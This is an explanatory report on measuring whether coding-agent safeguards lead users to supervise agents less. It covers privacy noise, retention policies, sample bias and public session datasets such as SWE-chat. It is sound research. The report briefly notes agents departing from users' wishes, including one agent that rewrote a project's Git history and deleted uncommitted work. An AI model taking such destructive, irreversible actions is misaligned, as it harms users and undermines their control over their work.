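If users could choose whether to turn on the undo feature, the developer would have to adjust for differences between those who did and those who did not. *Differentially Private Estimation of Weighted Average Treatment Effects for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that few private methods exist for this. It proposes splitting the data into separate groups and estimating the effect in each, so that one person affects only one estimate, then combining the estimates and adding noise. In the simplest version, with 1,000 groups of 100 users and an epsilon of 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about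 2.8 percentage points. In the example with randomly chosen users, the effect was four points and the privacy noise was only 0.04 points. The paper also cites evidence that inserting private versions of separate components into an ordinary causal formula can bias the result. Randomly withholding the feature avoids most of these problems because the developer only has to compare counts.

### Rare harm, small groups and changing effects

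A year-long panel can measure some harms that Clio's samples would miss. Suppose the 100,000 users run 1,000,000 sessions a week, with the harm rates from the original undo example. About 10,400 incidents would occur in the first half of the year, and if all users faced the same risk, about 9,900 people would have at least one. In the second half, about 5,100 people would have at least one if nobody changed their behaviour, and about 7,500 if half of the feature's benefit were lost. Noise of 14 would not obscure the difference between those two figures, provided the logs recorded the harm.

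Severe harm is much rarer. If one in 10,000 of the 100,000 users lost a production database in the first half of the year, that would be 10 people, and an undo feature that halved the risk would reduce the number to 5. Noise of 14 would hide both numbers. Even without privacy protection, 100,000 users would be too few to measure an offset in harm this rare.

Small subgroups have a similar problem. Suppose the group includes 500 lawyers, of whom 50 became hands-off. A separate table for lawyers would not increase the privacy loss, since each person has one occupation, but the count of 50 would still have noise of 14. Searching many subgroups for the largest change makes this worse. With 200 occupations of 500 people each, there would be 800 cells, and the noisiest would typically be off by about 70. The occupation that seemed to have changed most might not have changed at all. According to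 *Differentially Private Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2022), detailed estimates for small groups are also the most likely to expose an individual's data.

The two-by-two table also misses effects that develop slowly. Someone who becomes hands-off in week 45 spends only eight of the last 26 weeks that way, so the table would probably still count them as hands-on. The developer could define "after" as the last three months, but then the table would miss people who relaxed when the feature arrived and became careful again after an accident.

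A table of first switches would have one cell for each of the 26 weeks after the launch and one for people who never switched. Each user would again fall in one cell, with noise of 14. The table could show whether most people switched immediately or over several months, but not whether they later switched back.

To follow switches in both directions, the developer would need a new two-by-two table for each of the 26 weeks. If it kept the total epsilon at 0.1, the noise on each cell would have a standard deviation of about 370, which would hide a weekly change of 200 but not a total of 10,000 switchers. Keeping the standard deviation at 14 in every table would raise the total epsilon to 2.6.

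## Data deletion, opt-ins and excluded customers

The year-long study needs each user's records to stay linked for 52 weeks, but developers delete many conversations within about a month. How long a session is kept depends on the product, the user's privacy settings and, for businesses, the contract, so the sessions kept long enough to study come from only some users.

### How long the providers keep conversations

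On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended the retention period to five years for people on Free, Pro and Max plans who let the company train models on their conversations, and left it at 30 days for those who don't. To keep using Claude, existing users had to decide by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training. The longer period covers only chats and coding sessions that a user starts or resumes after turning the training setting on.

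"Opting in" is a loose description of this choice, because some of the people who "opted in" just left a default in place. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic previously trained on conversations only if users explicitly allowed it, whereas the new terms permit it unless users turn the setting off.

The table gives the main rules at the three companies.

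| Product | How long the provider keeps conversations | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Free, Pro and Max plans | 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training | 28 August 2025 |
| Claude API, and Claude Code on business plans | 30 days, or not at all under a zero-retention contract | In force in December 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | In force in November 2026 |
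| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI checks for abuse | In force in November 2026 |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns activity-saving off | 27 March 2026 |
| Gemini models on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days, for prompts flagged as suspicious | In force in 2026 |

Each company makes exceptions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps conversations for up to two years if they are flagged for breaking its rules, and keeps its classifiers' safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts chats that the company has already separated from the user's account. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to keep chats that human reviewers have read, unlinked from the account, for up to three years.

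From May 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, including those of API customers without a zero-retention contract. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing the company wanted the conversations preserved as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the obligation ended on 26 September 2025. That October, OpenAI said that it still held some data from April to September in secure storage, and that only a small legal and security team could use it, solely to meet legal obligations. The preserved chats were therefore not available for research.

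### What zero-retention contracts remove

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing each request, so an analyst cannot later run Clio or any similar tool on those sessions.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero-retention contracts. If a customer has turned on metrics logging in Claude Code, the company may also keep usage statistics, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The contract does not cover an employee who signs in with a personal account, so some workplace sessions follow the consumer rules. At OpenAI, several API features, including one for agents, store data until the customer deletes it, even under a zero-retention contract.

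Developers have recently limited zero retention for their strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of storage since 9 June 2026 for a group that now includes Claude Fable 5.2, with exceptions for some approved organisations. Anthropic says it needs the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Google also logs all prompts and responses for these Claude models on its cloud for up to 30 days. More business traffic from the most capable agents is now stored for a month, but the companies keep it to look for misuse, and Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default.

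### Storage limits in EU law

The storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to keep data that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires. Organisations may keep it longer for research and statistics if they add safeguards. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, so a developer might hope to avoid the limit by turning conversations into counts.

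The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, a developer cannot satisfy the storage limitation principle by producing anonymous data while keeping the original. Producing the anonymous data also counts as processing personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis for it. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final version may differ.

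The draft sets three tests for anonymity. No combination of attributes in the data should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer something meaningful about an individual. Totals can fail the third test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes a combined salary of €550,000 for its six engineers, while an internal report gives €480,000 for a team of five of them. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

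### Slow changes and short records

A developer that keeps sessions for 30 days can compare at most about 15 days before a safeguard with 15 days after it. That would be enough if users reacted at once. But if the risky share of sessions rises steadily from 4% to 6% over the 26 weeks after an undo feature arrives, it averages only 4.08% in the first 15 days. For a safeguard that halves harm, the comparison would give an offset of 2%, while the eventual offset would be 50%.

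Waiting until the end of the six months does not help, because the developer will have deleted the earlier sessions by then. Regular Clio runs would preserve the totals, since published counts remain after the transcripts are deleted. The totals would show the rise from 4% to 6%, but not whether the same people changed, and nobody could later produce a joint table that wasn't requested at the time.

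For Claude Code users who have not allowed training, the transcripts that survive after a year are mostly ones that Anthropic's systems flagged or that users sent in as feedback. An analyst who compared these with ordinary recent sessions would probably conclude that agents had become much safer, even if they had not.

Users who allow training leave a longer record, but researchers may not be able to use it to follow individuals over time. Anthropic keeps their data in "a de-identified format", and its policy does not specify whether one person's sessions remain linked. Without those links, five years of data would be repeated cross-sections rather than a panel.

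### The missing baseline

Deletion also prevents analysts from applying new measures to old behaviour. Suppose Anthropic decided in December 2026 to count how often users let an agent change a live database without a backup, and wanted a baseline from before the auto mode trial began on 24 March 2026. For Claude Code users who had not allowed training, the 30-day rule removed the last pre-trial sessions by about 22 April, so analysts could not run a classifier written in December on them.

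For users who had allowed training, the baseline could reach back to autumn 2025. For checkpoints, which arrived in September 2025, it would cover about a month at most, because the five-year retention period had been available only since 28 August. Even that month would be stored only for people who accepted the new terms quickly.

Correcting a classifier causes a similar problem if the old transcripts have been deleted. In the earlier labelling example, false alarms made a true risky share of 4% look like 6.5%. Suppose the developer saved the 6.5% figure in May, deleted the transcripts, and switched to an error-free classifier in September, when the true share was 6%. Risky delegation would appear to have fallen slightly, although it had risen by half.

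Running the old model on September's sessions as well would give 8.2% and reveal the rise. Staff could also measure the old model's error rates in September and use them to correct the May figure to 4%. But the developer may have retired the old model by then, and nobody can check whether its error rates were the same in May.

Anthropic may keep a flagged session's safety score for five years after deleting the session. During those years, an analyst could count high scores but could not reread a session to check whether its score was right.

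### Who remains in the sample

Anthropic excluded business and API customers from METR's sample of Claude Code sessions, which came only from consumer users who had opted in to data use. If the people left out respond differently to a safeguard, the estimated offset will be wrong however large the sample is.

The invented example below again uses the undo feature that halves harm. Before the feature arrived, the population had 400 incidents a week and everyone had the same risk of harm. Thirty percent of users opt in and do not change their behaviour. The other 70% take more risk, so they lose half of the benefit.

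| | Opted in (30%) | Everyone else (70%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents before the feature | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Expected after, with unchanged behaviour | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Observed after | 60 | 210 | 270 |
| Offset | 0% | 50% | 35% |

A study of the opted-in users would report an offset of 0%, while the truth is 35%. The general rule is

true offset = *s* × offset inside the sample + (1 − *s*) × offset outside it

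where *s* is the sampled users' share of the harm reduction expected with unchanged behaviour. It equals their share of users only if everyone carries the same risk. If each person outside the sample ran twice the risk of an opted-in user, the true offset would be 41%. If the opted-in users ran twice the risk, it would be 27%. And if an analyst knew only that the offset among the other users was somewhere between 0% and 100%, the true figure could be anything from 0% to 70%.

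The direction of the error is hard to guess. People who let a company train on their data may also trust its safeguards more, which would make the sample exaggerate the offset. People who opt out may do so because their work is sensitive, so they could be more careful than average, or their mistakes could do more harm. Those who left the training setting on by default may also accept other defaults, such as auto mode, without much thought.

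Opted-in users can also withhold particular conversations. OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, and Anthropic treats incognito chats the same way. If people use these modes for their most sensitive work, the sample will understate how much they delegate when the stakes are high.

Excluding businesses probably matters more. An agent at a company may have access to production systems, customer records or payments, so each careless session could do more damage than one on a hobby project. But companies also have backups and code review, which may catch mistakes that an individual would miss. A consumer sample can't show which effect is larger.

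Usage statistics offer a partial check, because they cover more people than the transcripts do. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code sends operational metrics, without code or file paths, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic could compare opted-in and other users on metrics recorded for both, such as number of sessions or amount of code changed. If both groups' usage changed similarly after a safeguard was introduced, the opted-in sample would look more trustworthy. But these metrics cannot show whether the agent was editing a test script or a payroll system. They are also off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, as many businesses do.

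### Saving counts before the transcripts go

A developer could avoid much of the loss by deciding in advance what to measure and saving a few numbers per person before deleting the transcripts. Each week, a program could record how many sessions each user ran and how many of those were on auto-approve, were risky, were both, or caused visible harm. For 100,000 users over a year, that makes 26 million numbers, which would fit on a phone. The two-by-two table of hands-on and hands-off users needs only the first two counts.

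Companies already keep derived data of this kind when they have a use for it. Google deletes Gemini app chats after 18 months by default but keeps information about usage frequency until the user deletes their account. Anthropic keeps safety scores for seven years.

The saved counts would still be personal data. A sequence of five numbers a week for 52 weeks almost certainly belongs to only one person, so the table would fail the EDPB's first test even without names. The developer would need a legal basis for keeping the table and would have to delete it when the study ended. The developer could reduce the risk by replacing each user's weekly numbers with a single hands-on or hands-off label after six months, but could not then change the definition of "hands-off".

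Anthropic would also have to reconcile the counts with its privacy promises. It describes its research use of Clio as "never analyzing any specific individual or customer’s behavior". Anthropic would arguably keep this promise if a program turned a table of each person's habits into totals and no employee read the table, but users might disagree.

Saved counts also depend on the classifier used at the time. The developer would have to measure the classifier's error rates within the month, while people could still check its labels against the transcripts. Any type of risk that nobody thought of beforehand would still have no baseline.

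### Short links between sessions

A developer that does not want to keep year-long records could link each person's sessions for only 30 days at a time. In each window, it would calculate how much the same people's risky share changed between the first 15 days and the next 15, publish the average and delete the links. Twelve overlapping windows would cover six months, and the sum of their averages would give the total change.

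This method works well with new classifiers because the data from both halves of a window still exist when the developer analyses them. The developer can score both halves with the latest classifier and switch to a better one in the next window without creating a false jump. Statisticians link price indexes in a similar way when the products in shops change.

However, errors add up across windows. If each window uses a fresh sample and has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the total has a standard error of about 0.35 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 4% to 6% but not a rise of half a point. The method also measures only the average change, so it can't distinguish a few people becoming reckless from many becoming slightly less careful.

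### Panels of volunteers

Volunteers could agree to be studied for a year, for research only, separately from any decision about training. Claude Code already asks for something similar on a small scale. After a satisfaction survey, it may ask whether Anthropic can look at the session's transcript. Anthropic keeps these shared transcripts for up to six months and does not train on them. But users decide session by session, and they may be most willing to share sessions that went badly.

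Researchers could also run a panel without the developer's help. Claude Code stores each transcript in plain text on the user's computer for 30 days by default, and users can extend that period. Volunteers could keep a year of sessions and hand them over, much as some programmers have published their session logs. The transcripts could contain passwords or an employer's code, which a volunteer may have no right to share.

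Such a panel would probably be small, which would limit what it could show. The seven-person trial in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covered only one month and omitted the participants' work with other coding agents. A person who moved risky tasks to another product would therefore have seemed to become more careful.

Suppose 300 volunteers each run 260 sessions in the six months before a safeguard is introduced and 260 in the six months after. If individual changes in the risky share typically vary by 10 percentage points, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a rise from 4% to 6% would be detectable. With seven volunteers, the standard error would be 3.8 points. Harm would be difficult to measure even with 300 volunteers. At the rate in the undo example, they would have about 31 incidents before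 the safeguard, then 16 if their behaviour did not change or 23 if half of the benefit were lost. Chance alone could produce the difference between 16 and 23. Volunteers also know that someone will read their sessions, which may make them more careful than usual.

### Studies inside customers' own systems

Business customers may be able to fill the largest gap themselves. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of its staff's use of Claude. It stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions for six years by default, or for a period the organisation sets, unless zero retention applies. A company could therefore run a new classifier on sessions that predate a safeguard. It also has records of its own outages and data losses, which would show harm that appeared long after a session.

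The employer would then be studying its own staff, who might reasonably fear that it would use the results to judge them. Few companies would have enough serious incidents to estimate offset on their own, and most would hesitate to publish them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how automated systems examine related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem. A similar program could count risky and unsupervised sessions at each company and send the developer noisy totals to combine, provided that customers kept the text long enough and agreed to the study.

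## SWE-chat: public session logs given by consent

Some programmers publish their agent sessions in full. *SWE-chat*, a dataset from Stanford University, collects these sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its September 2026 version holds about 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories (projects stored with their full history of changes), including 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Anyone can open a transcript and read what the user and the agent did, which Clio and Urania are designed to prevent. But the dataset is small compared with those in AI developers' own studies, and it includes only volunteers.

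### How a session becomes public

The programmers in SWE-chat use Entire, an open-source tool that connects to the coding agent and to Git, the software that records a project's changes. When a programmer commits a change, or saves it to the project's history, Entire stores the prompts, replies and tool calls that led to it and adds an identifier to the commit so that others can find the transcript. The Stanford team's software searches GitHub for these logs, keeps those whose licences allow redistribution, and removes names, email addresses and passwords.

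The Stanford team describes the programmers as having explicitly opted in. Installing Entire is a deliberate step, but according to its documentation, it uploads transcripts with the code by default, and anyone can read them if the repository is public. Some people may have wanted a record of their own work without thinking about researchers.

The documentation also advises people to use a private repository for sensitive work. Those who follow this advice keep their most consequential sessions out of SWE-chat, so the dataset probably understates how often people delegate risky tasks.

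### Code history as an outcome record

The researchers use the link to the code history to trace what happened to the agents' code. They replay every edit the agent made, in order, mark each line it wrote, and check which of these lines appear in the commit. In the 48% of sessions that they could match clearly to particular commits, 59.4% of the code that agents produced appeared in the commits. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest.

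The team also sorts sessions by the share of committed code the agent wrote, and calls a session "vibe coding" if that share is at least 99%.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed lines written by the agent | None | Some, but under 99% | At least 99% |
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's code that survived into commits | Not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
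| New vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The 14-day average share of sessions that were vibe coding rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September. Some of the rise may come from new contributors, since the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 between the April and September versions and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Vibe coding also does not have to mean less supervision, because a user can let the agent write everything and still check every line. In Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. This rate was about the same in all three modes and stayed fairly stable from January to September. However, the small model that assigned these labels agreed with human experts on only 79 of 100 test prompts. At that error rate, the true share could be from 25% to 67%,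 depending on how many of the mistakes were false alarms and how many were missed complaints.

The researchers counted vulnerabilities by running Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits added 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines as human-only commits. About a third of all new findings came from one rule, which flags build scripts that refer to outside components by a label whose target can change.

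Commit size may also exaggerate the gap. The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits can account for at most about 6% of all added lines. The other modes must therefore include some very large commits. If these contain imported or machine-generated files, they would lower the rate per line even if people's own code were no safer.

Despite these problems, the vulnerability count could be used as cyclist deaths were in the seat-belt studies, because an undo function does not protect against a security flaw that nobody notices. If users checked code less carefully after getting an undo function, new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines should rise. The analyst would have to compare similar commits from before and after the launch, and would need a lot of code, since it takes about 210,000 added lines to produce 100 findings at the vibe-coding rate.

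### Following the same developers

The researchers can identify returning users. Of the 589 people they count, 78% contributed more than one session, so they could in principle follow roughly 460 people over time. Contributors average about 30 sessions each, but the distribution is uneven, and Entire's own repository supplies 16% of the total. If 4% of sessions are risky, a typical contributor would have about one risky session in the whole dataset, so only an average over several hundred people could show a change.

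The dates also make it hard to compare behaviour before and after a change. Entire launched publicly on 10 February 2026, five months after Claude Code's checkpoints, so there is almost no behaviour from before checkpoints to compare. Auto mode became the default on 14 August, and the September version ends three weeks later. If sessions were spread evenly over the collection period, those weeks would contain about 1,300 Claude Code sessions, of which about 50 would be risky at a share of 4%. A rise to 6% would add about 25 more, and a few busy programmers could account for the whole increase. The Stanford team keeps adding data, so later versions should cover a longer period after auto mode became the default.

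SWE-chat offers a possible comparison group because it covers eight widely used coding agents. When Anthropic changes a safeguard in Claude Code, people who use OpenAI's Codex or another agent keep their old protections. An analyst could compare how much the risky share changed in each group. But the other agents together account for less than a third of sessions, and their developers also release new models and features.

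### Approval settings in the logs

Answering the third offset question requires a record of both supervision and risk for each session. The logs contain good evidence of risk, because more than 45% of tool calls are shell commands, and their text shows whether the agent deleted files or connected to a remote server.

Evidence about supervision is weaker because *SWE-chat* reports no permission settings. But Claude Code records the current permission mode next to the user's messages in its transcripts, and Entire stores the transcripts in the original repositories, so an analyst could probably recover the setting for many Claude Code sessions.

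The recorded mode is not always the user's choice. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, but a session starts in manual mode if auto mode is selected but unavailable. Changes during a session are more informative. A user who switches to manual approval just before the agent accesses a server has probably decided to watch more closely.

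### New questions for old sessions

Other researchers can use the same transcripts to study new questions, which Anthropic's pilot partners could not do. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that programmers had published using another logging tool. They had GPT-5.4 find every episode in which the agent departed from what the programmer wanted and the programmer objected.

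The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. A second pass checked whether the transcript supported each one and discarded 46%. In some of the discarded episodes, the model had flagged the agent's conduct as a problem but the programmer had not complained. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. The researchers could measure the first pass's overcount because they could read the transcripts.

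In 90.5% of the 16,118 remaining episodes, the only harm to the programmer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversed damage to the code or the system, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

With 11 cases in more than 20,000 sessions, an analyst could not tell whether a safeguard had halved serious harm. The count of 11 is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in 64% of 100 test episodes, the lowest accuracy of any label. At a rate of 11 in 16,118, a test set of 100 would probably contain no hard-to-reverse cases, so it can't show how well the model recognises them.

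Tang and colleagues also linked consecutive sessions in the same repository. A session contained such an episode 52% of the time if the previous session did, and 34% of the time if it did not. An offset study would therefore need to cluster standard errors by project, as Anthropic's June 2026 study did by user.

### Sessions that never reach the log

SWE-chat has no record of a session if the user abandons everything the agent produced, because there is no commit. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are. Recorded sessions scored an average of 73 out of 100 for success, but if a fifth of all sessions had gone unrecorded and would have scored zero, the average would be 59.

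This gap could bias a test of an undo function, because the feature makes it easier to throw work away. Suppose the agent damages a live database in 100 of every 10,000 sessions, and the undo function restores only code. If users abandon the code in 50 of those sessions before the feature arrives and in 80 afterwards, the number of recorded incidents falls from 50 to 20, even though the agent damages databases as often as before.

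### Copilot's public pull requests

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent offers a second public source that does include abandoned work. A programmer assigns it a task, and the agent works on its own before opening a pull request. In public repositories, anyone can read its sessions, whether or not the programmer uses the result. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) covers the sessions behind 7,581 pull requests created between August and November 2025 in 1,602 repositories. Programmers accepted 69% of these pull requests.

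The researchers define a human intervention as a comment that tells the agent to do more work, and 58% of the pull requests had none. Many programmers supervised by changing the code themselves. Among the accepted pull requests without an intervention, 38% contained extra commits by the programmer, often to add to the agent's work or correct it. Only about 22% of all the pull requests were accepted with no intervention and no extra commits, and people had still discussed the change in some of these.

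The records cannot show how carefully anyone read the code before accepting it. They also contain no approval settings to compare, because the agent works alone until it proposes a change. Sohail and colleagues did not follow the code after acceptance, so a change that later broke a live service would count as a success. Their sample leaves out projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and work that programmers do with Copilot in their own editors.

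Whether developers check an agent's code is also a poor guide to whether they check its actions, such as contacting outside services. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, of whom 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

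### Testing private-data methods on public logs

Public logs may be most useful for checking the tools that developers use on private data. Anthropic's outside partners practised on WildChat, which has no tool calls. With SWE-chat, a research team could write a facet such as "Did the agent change a live system without the user checking?", run it on agent sessions, check the mistakes and revise the wording repeatedly, without a privacy review. Anthropic has already used the dataset in a small way, to illustrate the expertise levels in its June 2026 study of Claude Code.

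The team could also label a few thousand public sessions by hand, calculate the facet's sensitivity and specificity, and use them to correct the share that Clio reports for private traffic. To test the whole pipeline, it could run Clio's method on SWE-chat with an aggregation minimum and compare the published groups with the full transcripts to see which kinds of harm had disappeared.

The correction works only if the model makes mistakes at the same rates on private sessions as on public ones. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.97 on public sessions and 0.95 on private ones, perhaps because company projects use unfamiliar names for their systems. Suppose also that the true share of private sessions that are risky rises from 4% to 6%. The table applies the public error rates to the private labels.

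| Private sessions | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risky share | 4.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| Share the model labels risky | 8.4% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Share after correction with public error rates | 6.2% | 8.2% | 31% |

The corrected figures rise by almost exactly two percentage points, as they should, because the extra false alarms are nearly the same in both periods. But both figures are too high, so the relative growth looks smaller than it is. For a safeguard that halves harm, the analyst would report an offset of 31% instead of 50%.

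Error rates would probably differ for several reasons. SWE-chat's cleaning process removes database addresses along with passwords, and a model may need those addresses to recognise a live database. The labelling model's training data may also have included some of the public projects. Risky sessions are probably so rare in open-source work that the sensitivity estimate would rest on few examples.

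The two populations differ on simple measures that need no labelling model. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. Within SWE-chat, the share of agent code that survived into commits was 44% in the April version and 59% in the September one, as the contributors and agents changed. Error rates measured in April might not hold for public sessions in September, let alone for private ones.

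Anthropic could test the transfer by hand-labeling a few hundred of the transcripts that Claude Code users share after the product's satisfaction survey. It could then compare the model's error rates on them with those on SWE-chat. The test would still miss people who never share a session and companies whose contracts forbid storing sessions.
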